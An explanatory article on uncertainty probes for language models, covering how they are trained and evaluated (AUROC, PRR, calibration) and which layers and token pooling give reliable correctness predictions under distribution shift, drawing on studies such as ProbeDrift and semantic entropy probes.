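# Which layers and tokens give reliable uncertainty probes for language models, in short and long answers

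## How an uncertainty probe works and how its reliability is measured

An uncertainty probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to predict whether the answer the model has just given is correct. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so the text alone gives little indication of whether an answer is correct. An operator can use the probe's scores, if they are usable, to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. Probes also take little compute because they need only one generated answer, whereas many other methods generate several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree.

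Anyone who builds a probe has to choose which layer and which tokens it reads. Many builders use the final layer, or only the last token of the answer. An alternative is to take a layer near the middle of the network and average its activations over all the answer's tokens. Whether that is more reliable, and whether it stays so for long answers, depends partly on how one measures reliability.

### From a question to hidden states

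When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers, receives the question "What is the capital of France?", it first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then updates every vector, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier in the text. The vector for token t after layer l is that token's hidden state, h(l, t). *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation and counts the input vectors as layer 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, h(16, t) therefore comes from the middle layer and h(32, t) from the final one.

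Only the final layer's hidden state, h(32, t), is used directly to predict the next token. An output head, essentially one matrix multiplication, converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1. At the last token of the question, "Paris" might have a probability of 0.90 and "London" 0.02. The model picks a token (under greedy decoding, always the most probable one), appends it to the text, computes its hidden states, and repeats the process until it produces an end marker.

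A language model outputs probabilities of the next token, which are at best indirect evidence about truth. If the model samples instead of decoding greedily, it will sometimes pick an unlikely token. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, illustrate this with a model that answers the same question "Paris", "Paris" and then "London". A confidence score therefore has to apply to a particular answer to the question, not just the question.

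### Training the probe

Liu and colleagues write the training procedure as a short algorithm. The builder starts from a dataset of questions with known answers and lets the language model answer each one. A scoring function compares every answer with its reference and returns a label between 0 and 1. For each question and answer the builder then extracts a vector of features from the model's internals, and fits an ordinary supervised model that predicts the label from the features. The language model itself does not change. When a new question arrives there is no reference to compare with: the model answers, the same kind of features go into the fitted probe, and out comes a score. (The features need not even come from the model that wrote the answer. Any open model can read the question and answer together and supply its own activations, which is how the method reaches models whose internals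 are closed.)

The simplest probe is linear. Write f for the feature vector, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a constant. Then

P(answer is correct) = σ(w·f + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·f multiplies each feature by its weight and sums the results. The probe then adds b, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. With two features f = (1.0, 0.5), weights w = (1.2, −0.8) and b = 0.2, the total is 1.0 and the probe's output is 0.73. Training adjusts w and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the true label. Here the loss is 0.31 if the answer was right and 1.31 if it was wrong. A linear probe on one hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B works the same way with 4,096 weights.

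Srey and colleagues collect greedy answers to about 1,000 questions per dataset, label each answer 1 or 0, and use 80% for training and 20% for testing. They standardise every feature with the mean and spread of the training part, and stop training once performance on validation data no longer improves. Labelling takes the most work, but fairly few labels are enough. On Qwen-3-8B, strong features reached a useful level at around 128 to 256 labelled examples, with modest gains after that.

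Two variations are common. One replaces the single weighted sum with a small multi-layer network, as in SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). The other trains the probe on a graded score instead of a correct-or-incorrect label. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses AlignScore, a score from a small model that judges whether a reference text supports the answer. Whether the label is graded or not, the probe learns to predict it, including any errors it contains.

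### What goes into the probe

A 32-layer model produces 1,280 hidden states for a 40-token answer, containing more than five million numbers in total. No one trains a probe on all of them with a thousand examples, so the builder has to reduce the input, which involves three choices.

The builder of a probe chooses a layer, a feature type and a way to pool tokens. For the layer, the probe might read the hidden state h(16, t) instead of h(32, t). It could also read a different type of feature, such as the ten highest next-token probabilities at each step, which is a far shorter input. Pooling is needed because a linear probe takes one vector of fixed length, while even "The capital of France is Paris" has at least six tokens. The builder might average the vectors of all the tokens or keep only the vector of the last one.

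### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

When a probe is used to decide which answers to discard, only how it ranks them matters. The most common measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses an equivalent definition, the probability that a failed answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one.

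AUROC requires every answer to be labelled right or wrong, which is awkward for a summary with one error in it. Researchers often pick a threshold on some quality score and count everything above it as correct. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) object in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that the choice of threshold has been quite arbitrary and makes results from different papers impossible to compare.

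The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) does without the threshold. The evaluator sorts the answers by uncertainty, discards the most uncertain fraction, and takes the mean quality of the rest. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) applies exactly this procedure to programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, where quality is naturally a matter of degree. Repeating it for larger and larger fractions gives a rejection curve, and PRR compares the area under that curve (AUC) with two others:

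PRR = (AUC of the score − AUC of random) / (AUC of the oracle − AUC of random).

The oracle is a hypothetical score that rejects the worst answers first. Suppose a model gives two right answers, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D, and the probe rejects them in the order C, A, D, B.

| Answers rejected | Kept by the probe | Mean correctness, probe | Mean correctness, oracle | Mean correctness, random |
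|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | A, B, D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | B, D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

With so few answers, we can use the average of each column instead of the area. The probe gains 0.17 over chance and the oracle gains 0.29. PRR is the ratio of these gains, which is 0.57 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The probe loses over 40% of the possible gain through one mistake, discarding the right answer A before the wrong answer D. AUROC for the same four answers is 0.75, because the probe orders three of the four right-wrong pairs correctly. A PRR of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance, and a negative PRR means it tends to discard good answers first. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls estimates with a negative PRR "perverse".

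A drawback of PRR is that researchers compute it over different ranges of the rejection curve under the same name. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses only the first 50% of the curve, on the grounds that hardly anyone would reject more than half of a system's answers. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to match the share of hallucinations in each. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If the example above stops at 50% rejection, only the first three rows count, and the same probe's PRR falls from 0.57 to 0.25.

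The 2020 definition differs again in that an oracle corrects the rejected predictions instead of removing them, and the curve tracks the remaining errors. This version gives a PRR of 0.50 on the four answers. Because the definitions differ, comparing PRR values is safe within a study but risky between studies.

### Calibration

A user who sees "80% confident" wants about 80% of such answers to be right. That property is calibration, and good ranking does not guarantee it. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes as a weighted average of the gaps between accuracy and confidence. The evaluator sorts n answers into M bins by confidence and computes

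ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(B_m) the share of them that are right and conf(B_m) their mean confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) works through the formula step by step. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and Srey and colleagues use ten bins of equal width.

Suppose a probe assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of two right answers and 0.85 to each of two wrong ones. It ranks both right answers above both wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in the upper bin and 0.85 in the lower one, so its ECE is 0.45, which is very poor. A probe that assigns 0.50 to all four answers has an ECE of 0 but is useless for choosing among them.

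Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Vashurin and colleagues use held-out data to fit a curve that maps raw scores to expected quality. The curve never reverses the order of the scores, so it makes them interpretable while preserving the ranking. For the same reason, it can't correct answers that the probe ranked in the wrong order. Most comparisons of layers and tokens therefore report AUROC or PRR, which measure ranking.

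### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

All of these measures depend on the test data. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the dataset that supplied the training examples. An out-of-distribution test changes the dataset, the task or the format, as happens when someone trains a probe on a benchmark and then points it at real users' questions. "Out-of-distribution" covers anything from a mild change to a drastic one. Stacey and colleagues therefore test each dataset under five training conditions, always with 1,800 training examples. For SciQ, a set of science questions with answers of one or two words, the conditions look like this:

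| Setting | Training data for a probe tested on SciQ |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 1,800 examples from SciQ's own training data |
| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, both question answering and summarisation |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 medical questions from MedQUAD |
| Different-task | 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 dialogue summaries from SamSum |

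Leave-one-out is the mildest of the four shifts, because the mixture still contains other short factual questions. But the four do not form a clean scale, because changing the task usually also changes the subject, difficulty and answer length, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these effects. When they trained a middle-layer SAPLMA probe on a different task with five random seeds, PRR on SciQ had a standard deviation of 0.10, and averaging over three datasets halved it. A gap of a few hundredths between two probes is therefore weak evidence in this setting that one is better.

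Srey and colleagues sort their datasets by answer format into short answers, yes/no verification and multiple choice, and call a test "cross task" when it moves from one format to another. They therefore count a move from trivia questions to multiple choice as a change of task, whereas Stacey and colleagues classify both as question answering.

### The untrained baseline

A probe needs labelled training data, so it should be compared with a method that needs no labels, usually maximum sequence probability (MSP). MSP is the probability the model gave its own answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the model wrote a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, MSP is 0.72. MSP involves no training, so changing the training data does not affect its score, which is the same in all five rows of the table above. Vashurin and colleagues found MSP hard to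 beat on short outputs and complained that many studies leave it out. In 2026, Stacey and colleagues still found that 46% of the probing papers they surveyed lacked a strong untrained baseline.

MSP works less well on long outputs. Forty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.13 even if the sentence is true, and much of the missing probability belongs to other wordings of the same fact. In the benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues, the PRR of MSP fell from 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 on outputs of more than 210, though translations and summaries are mostly among the longer outputs, so the type of task changes along with the length. With Llama-3.1-8B, Stacey and colleagues measured 0.57 on short answers and −0.01 on long ones. MSP is therefore a strong baseline for short answers but a very weak one for long answers, where a probe that beats it may still be poor.

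The meaning of "MSP", like that of "PRR", varies between papers. Srey and colleagues use "MSP" for the mean of the highest token probability at each step, which would be about 0.95 for the forty-token sentence instead of 0.13.

### What counts as a long answer

"Long-form" has no agreed meaning. In the study by Stacey and colleagues, short answers average 1.5 to 2.5 words, depending on the dataset, and "long-form" answers average 20.9 to 54.4 words, or one sentence to a short paragraph. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) contrasts "short-form" question answering, with the multiple-choice test MMLU as its example, with "long-form" question answering scored by AlignScore. There the term seems to refer to free text more than to any particular length. Srey and colleagues let the model write much longer answers, up to 512 tokens about a person, a city or a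 film. They then split the text into single factual claims and give each claim its own label and probe score, so each score covers one short claim rather than the whole text.

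## Layer-by-layer measurements on a single dataset

The most direct way to find the best layer is a layer sweep, which means training the same probe separately on each layer and comparing the scores. The training and test examples usually come from the same dataset, so only the layer varies. The best scores come from the middle of the network in some published sweeps and from near its end in others, partly because the probes predict different things and are applied to different text.

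### SAPLMA and the first sweeps

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran an early layer sweep on OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, both now several generations old. They doubted the final layer because they expected it to be used mainly to produce the next token. They also expected layers near the input to hold mostly low-level information about the text, so they tested five of the 32 layers, from the middle onwards: 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.

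Azaria and Mitchell's dataset has 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. Most come from tables of facts. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and swapping in a value from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier, SAPLMA, takes the language model's hidden state at the last token of a statement. It has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a sigmoid output. With a 4,096-number input, it has about 1.1 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, with three random initialisations each time. This is a little harder than a purely in-distribution test because the topic changes, though the sentence pattern mostly stays the same.

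They then tested the OPT probes on 245 sentences that OPT had written and three people had checked for truth. The table gives the probes' accuracy; guessing would score about 0.50.

| Layer | OPT-6.7b, dataset statements | Llama-2-7b, dataset statements | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.652 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| 20 | 0.710 | 0.806 | 0.603 |
| 24 | 0.689 | 0.762 | 0.613 |
| 28 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.636 |
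| 32 (final) | 0.645 | 0.711 | 0.619 |

On the dataset statements, the probe on Llama-2-7b's middle layer, layer 16, beats the probe on the final layer by 12 percentage points. Layer 16 was the earliest layer tried, so an even earlier layer could do better. In OPT, layer 20 is best, and layer 16 is barely better than the final layer.

The last column shows the opposite pattern. On sentences that OPT wrote itself, the middle layer does worst of the five and layer 28 does best. AUROC is also lowest for layer 16 (0.66) and highest for layer 28 (0.76). Azaria and Mitchell called this "somewhat perplexing" and offered no explanation. The result matters because a deployed probe is used on the model's own output. But it comes from one old model and 245 sentences, so I would not base a rule on it in either direction.

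### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, changed what the probe predicts. Their probes estimate semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. To compute it, they sample ten answers and group those that entail each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

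H = −Σ p_k · log p_k.

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. Ten answers split six, three and one among three meanings give 0.90, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Kossen and colleagues divide the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that minimises the squared variation within the two groups. They then train a linear probe to predict the group from a single hidden state. The ten samples are needed only for training, and the labels come from the model's own answers, so no one has to supply correct ones.

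They read the hidden state at either the last token of the question or the last token of the answer. The answer position works slightly better, but the question position takes less compute because an operator could decline a question before the model generates an answer.

With short answers of about 15 characters, AUROC for predicting high entropy generally rises towards the later layers and reaches 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. With one-sentence answers of about 100 characters, AUROC peaks at intermediate layers more often. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly represent the next token, which is often the answer itself in a one-word answer, but in a full sentence often concerns grammar or wording and has little to do with whether the model knows the answer.

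That explanation is plausible, but their own choice of layers supports it only partly. For their summary results they joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, choosing the five with the highest average AUROC on in-distribution data. They did this separately for the entropy probes and for ordinary probes trained on correctness:

| Model and answer length | Number of layers | Chosen for entropy | Chosen for correctness |
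|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, short | 32 | 28–32 | 18–22 |
| Mistral-7B, short | 32 | 28–32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3-3.8B, short | 32 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 80 | 76–80 | 75–79 |
| Llama-2-70B, one sentence | 80 | 74–78 | 76–80 |
| Llama-3-70B, one sentence | 80 | 76–80 | 31–35 |

For one-sentence answers, the layers chosen for predicting entropy are still very late in both 70B models. The layers chosen for predicting correctness are around the middle in three settings and near the end in the other three. In Llama-3-70B, the layers chosen for the two targets are more than forty apart. The best layer for predicting entropy therefore does not indicate the best layer for predicting correctness, even in the same model.

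Changing the training target mattered more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. When Kossen and colleagues used both kinds of probe to detect wrong answers in-distribution, the average difference in AUROC was under three points in every setting. On datasets absent from training, the entropy probes scored 2.2 to 10.5 points higher. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly still did better than either probe, but took about ten times as much compute.

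### Middle against final layer in Llama models

Liu and colleagues compared hidden states from the middle layer (16) and the last layer (32) of 32-layer Llama models, using either the last token or an average over tokens. The middle layer was generally slightly better. Their probes are random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, so the result does not depend on linear probes, which most later sweeps use.

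On CoQA, a dataset of questions about a given passage, Llama-3-8B's hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.769, compared with 0.737 for features computed only from token probabilities. Both layers apparently contain usable information about correctness, and the choice between them makes little difference.

### A sweep over sixteen datasets

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) ran the broadest of these sweeps in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, using nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and 16 datasets, from trivia and school science to arithmetic and programming. On each dataset they trained one linear probe per layer and tested it in-distribution. Each probe uses the model's state before the answer begins to predict whether the answer will be right, as at the first position in Kossen and colleagues' study.

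In Mistral-7B, accuracy averaged over the datasets peaks at layer 17 of 32 and declines gradually on both sides. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer is 18. Across models, Cohen and colleagues put the most reliable range between half and three quarters of the depth, or layers 16 to 24 of a 32-layer model. They also found that precision, the share of answers flagged as wrong that were wrong, drops markedly in the final layers.

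Accuracy was higher and peaked several layers earlier in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B than in the base versions. Model size mattered much less, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama's peak accuracy only about 1.1 points below that of the larger Llama models. A builder who moves from a base model to its instruction-tuned version should therefore repeat the layer sweep rather than reuse the same layer.

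The probes' absolute accuracy is modest. With the best layer, Mistral-7B's probes average 0.69 over the 16 datasets, ranging from 0.550 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K to 0.782 on a set of questions about named entities. Cohen and colleagues compare these figures with a random baseline of 0.5, which is fair only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If a model fails four questions in five, a probe that always predicts "wrong" has an accuracy of 0.8 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, a problem that AUROC would have avoided.

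### Code generation in 2026

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis by Klassert (2026), mainly uses the final layer and deliberately skips an exhaustive layer sweep to concentrate on tokens and features. It refers to "middle-to-late" layers as best only when summarizing earlier studies, including Azaria and Mitchell's. Recent work on program code is sometimes cited for that claim, but this thesis is not independent support for it.

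Klassert's thesis shows that probes on the final layer can work well. He had four open models, with 24 to 64 layers, write programs for two benchmarks, and labelled each program by running the benchmark's tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 while reading a single token. Selecting tokens dynamically or reading whole sequences brought no consistent gain. He did not run the same probes on middle layers, so these results don't show how close 0.90 is to the best available.

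### How much a best layer means

A sweep shows where a particular kind of probe can read out correctness. A high score on new questions is good evidence that the hidden state contains something related to correctness. Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels to check that SAPLMA was not just memorising its examples, and training accuracy fell from 86.4% to 62.5%. A low score may mean that the information is absent from that layer, or that it is present in a form a linear probe cannot use.

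The ranking of layers is less certain than their scores, because neighbouring layers usually differ very little. For a probe with a true accuracy of 0.70 tested on 200 questions, the standard error is about 0.03, which is larger than many gaps between adjacent layers. Testing all layers on the same questions makes their differences somewhat more precise than this, since a hard question tends to lower every layer's score. On OPT's own sentences, layer 28 beat the final layer by 0.0175, or about four sentences out of 245. Azaria and Mitchell report that layer 28's lead over the other layers is statistically significant, but if the test compares their 14 training runs, as it appears to, it accounts for random variation in initialisation but not in which 245 sentences were used.

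Cohen and colleagues give no error bars because they argue that nine models and 16 datasets make statistical error negligible. That is reasonable for an average over all the datasets, but less so for one model's score on one dataset. Even the best layer of their smallest Llama scored only 0.444 on GSM8K, which is worse than chance.

Choosing the best layer on the test data also biases its score upward. If all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 0.70 and independent errors, each with the standard error of 0.03, the highest measured score would average about 0.77. A paper reporting only that score would overstate the probe's accuracy by seven points. Real layers make similar errors, so the actual bias is smaller, but it is always upward. Cohen and colleagues report only the best-performing layer in their table of results by dataset, and they describe training and test portions but no third portion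 for choosing the layer.

*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge back to their training data, avoids this problem by sweeping the layers for SAPLMA on a separate development set and keeping the one with the highest AUROC there. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) partly avoids it. It tries six layers and reports the best for each model and probe, but it chooses the layer on the original statements and keeps it fixed for altered versions of them, so the altered statements do not affect the choice.

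### Cues that belong to the dataset

A probe can score well by recognising the type of question, and holding out a development set does not prevent this. Kossen and colleagues found a clear case in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset and the only one of their four with many yes/no questions. Such questions allow few different answers, so they tend to have low semantic entropy. The probes for Llama-2-7B reached very high AUROC on BioASQ even in early layers, probably because recognising a yes/no question was enough. A layer sweep on this dataset alone would have made it look as if early layers encode the model's uncertainty.

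Kossen and colleagues also used TriviaQA to test whether the probe relies only on the type of question. They put a passage containing the answer before each question, which raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probabilities of high entropy, which were concentrated around 0.9 without the passages, also fell, although its training data had no such passages. The questions were the same in both conditions, so the probe must have used more than the question type.

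SAPLMA was trained only on affirmative statements, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found it failed on negated ones. Its good accuracy across six topics had not revealed this because the statements on every topic were affirmative. Cohen and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one dataset often fell to near chance on another.

The loss is sometimes smaller. When Liu and colleagues tested on CoQA, training on TriviaQA instead of CoQA lowered the AUROC of Llama-3-8B's hidden-state probe from 0.769 to 0.725, and that of the probe based on token probabilities from 0.737 to 0.714. The hidden-state probe's lead shrank to about a third of its original size. The best untrained score had an AUROC of 0.716, close to both probes trained on TriviaQA.

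## Experiments on layer choice when the data change

To find out which layer still works when the data change, researchers have to train probes on several layers and test each one on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Layer sweeps on a single dataset can't show this. Stacey and colleagues ran such a test, which they call ProbeDrift, with more than 2,000 probes and over 10,000 GPU hours.

### The design of ProbeDrift

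ProbeDrift has six test datasets. SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA have short answers. PubmedQA, which contains questions about biomedical research, and the news summarisation datasets XSum and CNN/DailyMail have long ones. ProbeDrift pairs each test dataset with the five training conditions described earlier for SciQ, which range from in-distribution data to a single dataset from a different task. For the two summarisation datasets, a different-task probe trains on question answering instead, with 300 examples from each of six datasets. Every condition uses 1,800 training examples in total, so probes trained on unfamiliar data have as many examples as the others.

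The main comparison covers Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It includes two versions of SAPLMA, one on the middle layer and one on the final layer. Both use the average hidden state of the answer's tokens. The correctness labels come from AlignScore, and the performance metric is PRR.

A full run for every layer would take a lot of compute, so Stacey and colleagues made the finer comparisons on a reduced version, ProbeDriftLight. It keeps SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA, and three of the five conditions: in-distribution, leave-one-out and different-task. Across all the methods they tried, scores on the reduced and full versions differed by at most 0.093 on average, and usually by less.

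### Middle and final layers under shift

The table gives the PRR of SAPLMA probes on ProbeDriftLight, first averaged over six models and then for Llama-3.1-8B alone. "Middle + 4" means four layers after the middle layer.

| Layer | Six models, in-distribution | Six models, leave-one-out | Six models, different-task | Llama, in-distribution | Llama, leave-one-out | Llama, different-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
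| Middle − 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Middle − 8 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Middle − 4 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Middle + 4 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Middle + 8 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Middle + 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Final | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

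On familiar data, the middle-layer probe scores 0.04 higher than the final-layer probe, a gap that a builder could reasonably ignore. The gap grows to 0.06 under leave-one-out training and to 0.15 when all the training data come from another task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three gaps are 0.08, 0.19 and 0.40, and the final-layer probe trained on another task ranks answers slightly worse than chance.

Averaged over the models, probes on layers from the middle to eight past it do about equally well under leave-one-out training, while probes on early layers transfer badly. Even the best scores are low, partly because probes on any layer hardly transfer to PubmedQA's long answers.

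### Models whose best layer comes later

The middle layer does better than the final one under both shifts in five of the six models: Llama-3.1-8B, its instruction-tuned version, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the layer four after the middle does even better, scoring 0.29 and 0.27 under the two shifts, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for the middle layer.

The instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B is the real exception to using the middle layer, because its final layer does better. Under leave-one-out training, the middle layer scores 0.09, the final layer scores 0.22, and layer 26 of 36, eight layers past the middle, scores 0.34. On a different task, the same three layers score 0.03, 0.11 and 0.20.

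*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also finds late peaks in three Qwen3 models, which have 28, 36 and 64 layers. The median best layer for detecting hallucinations is at 68–69% of the depth in the two smaller models and at 83–89% in the largest, depending on which token the probe reads. Its distance from the last layer varies less, from 7 to 11 layers, and layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B would fit that range. With the models pooled, the median best depth also varies by dataset, from 58% on TriviaQA to 89% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so the model family alone doesn't explain the late peaks.

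*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) likewise finds that no single layer is best everywhere. It describes a band of neighbouring layers that work well, whose position depends on the model. Averaging the predictions of probes on several good layers raised AUROC by only 0.0004 to 0.0086 over the best single layer. This gain is negligible, but averaging removes the need to find the best layer.

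All six models in the ProbeDrift layer table have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Stacey and colleagues left out larger models because of the cost. Based on the Qwen3 results, the halfway point may be a poor choice in larger models, but this is a guess from a single 32-billion-parameter model.

### Choosing a layer before seeing the new data

Without a reliable fixed rule, the usual approach is to run a layer sweep on the training data and keep the best layer. This works fairly well in ProbeDrift. Choosing the layer with the highest in-distribution score for each of the six models gives an average PRR of 0.32 under leave-one-out training and 0.23 on a different task, compared with 0.27 and 0.20 for always choosing the middle layer. Most of the improvement comes from Qwen, where the sweep correctly picks the later layer. The calculation slightly favors the sweep, because the in-distribution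 scores come from the same datasets that later serve as the unfamiliar ones.

Choosing a layer on in-distribution data can also fail badly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple affirmative statements, one probe per layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, so an in-distribution sweep gives no reason to prefer one of these layers to another. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always gave false statements higher truth scores than true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann found the same failure on negation in SAPLMA, and these results show that it depends on the layer.

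*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tests probes for a different problem, cases where a model's claim conflicts with the text it was given. The usual layer sweep selects layer 20, which had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 on the training dataset, compared with 0.82 at layer 28. But this is the wrong layer for a matched set of other examples, where layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.63, within the range expected by chance, and layer 28 had 0.98.

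*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a program is correct. It chooses the layer using all the in-distribution problems and only then scores the probes on the shifted set, so the shifted data don't affect the choice. A builder with several training datasets can go further by leaving one out of training and choosing the layer on it, which at least imitates the unfamiliar data the probe will face.

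No choice of layer helps if the probe has learned something that does not apply to the new data. The probes in *No Answer Needed* (2025) predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, and use a layer selected on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. When trained on TriviaQA, neither these probes nor the alternatives could predict any model's success on GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

### How firm the layer result is

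The scores in the ProbeDrift layer table come from one training run per probe. To see how much chance affected the scores, Stacey and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.1-8B runs on SciQ with five random seeds. The table of these repeated runs gives the mean PRR, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.29 (0.10) |
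| Final | 0.57 (0.03) | 0.08 (0.12) | −0.02 (0.18) |

Probes on the final layer are worse and less predictable under distribution shift, so two people who follow the same recipe could get quite different probes. The difference between the layers is still too large to be explained by random seeds. It is 0.31 in the different-task setting, more than three standard errors with five runs each, and even larger under leave-one-out training.

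The main table's gap of 0.40 between the middle and final layers for Llama-3.1-8B is probably nearer 0.2, because the table uses single different-task runs. The final layer's run on SciQ scored −0.33, far below the five-run mean of −0.02. Using the mean instead would raise the final layer's average over the three datasets from −0.10 to about 0. The middle layer's single run was lucky, and its five-run average over the three datasets is 0.22 instead of 0.30. A gap of about 0.2 is still substantial for a change that requires no extra resources.

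More training data does not remove the gap between the middle and final layers. With 7,200 examples, four times the original 1,800, Llama's middle layer scored 0.40 under leave-one-out training and 0.32 on a different task. The final layer scored 0.22 and 0.09, less than the middle layer scored with the original 1,800. These results are noisy, however, and the middle layer's different-task score fell to 0.17 with twice the original data.

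The middle layer also scores higher than the final layer when the probes are trained on AlignScore labels but tested against other measures of correctness. With exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference, the middle layer averages 0.46 and 0.30 across six models under the two shifts, and the final layer averages 0.40 and 0.18. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, gives lower scores, but the middle layer is still ahead. When GPT-5 judges the short answers of Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layer scores 0.54 under leave-one-out training and 0.48 on a different task, while the final layer scores 0.31 and −0.24.

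Stacey and colleagues also trained the middle-layer probe on GPT-5's judgements, still using AlignScore for testing. On short answers, the leave-one-out PRR rose from 0.52 to 0.56, while the different-task score barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.36. An LLM judge therefore seems at least as good as AlignScore as a source of training labels for short answers, though a modest gain from one model is not conclusive.

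The probe's architecture matters less than the layer, with one exception. Each probe in the following table reads the middle layer, and the scores are averages over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Probe | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA with one more layer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Small transformer, one layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
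| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, closed form | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, closed form with PCA | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

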